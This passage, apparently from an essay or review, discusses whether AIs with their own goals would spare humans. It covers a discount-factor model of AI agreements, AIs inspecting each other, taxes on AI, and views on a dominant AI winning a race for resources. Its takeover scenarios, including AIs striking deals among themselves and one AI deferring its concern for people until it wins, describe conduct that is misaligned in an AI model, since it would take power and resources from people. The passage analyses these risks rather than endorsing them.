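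As the essay accepts, these safeguards are much weaker if AI systems pursue their own goals. A misaligned adviser might not give the warning, and a misaligned manager might not pass on the profits. The AIs could still agree among themselves to spare people.

Suppose two AIs each gain 1 unit a year from knowing that people are alive, and either could gain 10 units once by breaking an agreement and taking people's land. People would then die, and neither AI would gain anything more from them. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 ÷ (1 − δ) to each AI, where δ is its discount factor, so an AI keeps it only if δ is at least 0.9. If the land were worth a million units, δ would have to be at least 0.999999. A very slight concern for people is therefore a poor basis for an agreement that relies only on patience. The agreement would be more secure as part of a larger treaty that also prevented war between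 the AIs, because they would lose much more by breaking it.

The AIs could make it hard to cheat on agreements, for example by inspecting one another's factories. If the agreements were binding, a single AI that cared about people might be enough to save them, since it could compensate the others for the tiny losses from sparing people. Otherwise, the AIs would have to match the speed of any AI that didn't care about people, or fight it, so even one such AI might be enough to doom them.

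Governments could legally require all AI companies to pay for people's upkeep, so that none would fall behind its competitors by paying. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, argues that people would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI even if such corporations grew rich. It adds that taxing AIs might discourage work less than taxing people does, because AIs may have no use for leisure.

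Timing is the main difficulty. *Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It overstates the evidence by claiming that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, when Oman spent heavily on public services. The advice is still sound, because voters have more influence over a government that needs their work. Duvenaud fears that competition between countries would force any party in power to restrict people's freedoms, especially once millions of unemployed citizens had time to protest. A tax in one country could also drive AI companies to another, so it would work best if the leading countries adopted it together.

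A dominant AI could end the competition. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive lead so easily that long fights over resources are unlikely. People's survival would then depend on whether that AI cared about them in the right way. Christiano thinks it more likely than Soares does that AIs will care about people, but he also worries more about conflict between several AIs, so competition is a bigger threat in the future he expects.

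A dominant AI that emerged from a close race would probably not have devoted many resources to people during it. It might still have cared about them but set that concern aside until it won. It would then have the resources to give them a planet, if enough of them were still alive to populate it.
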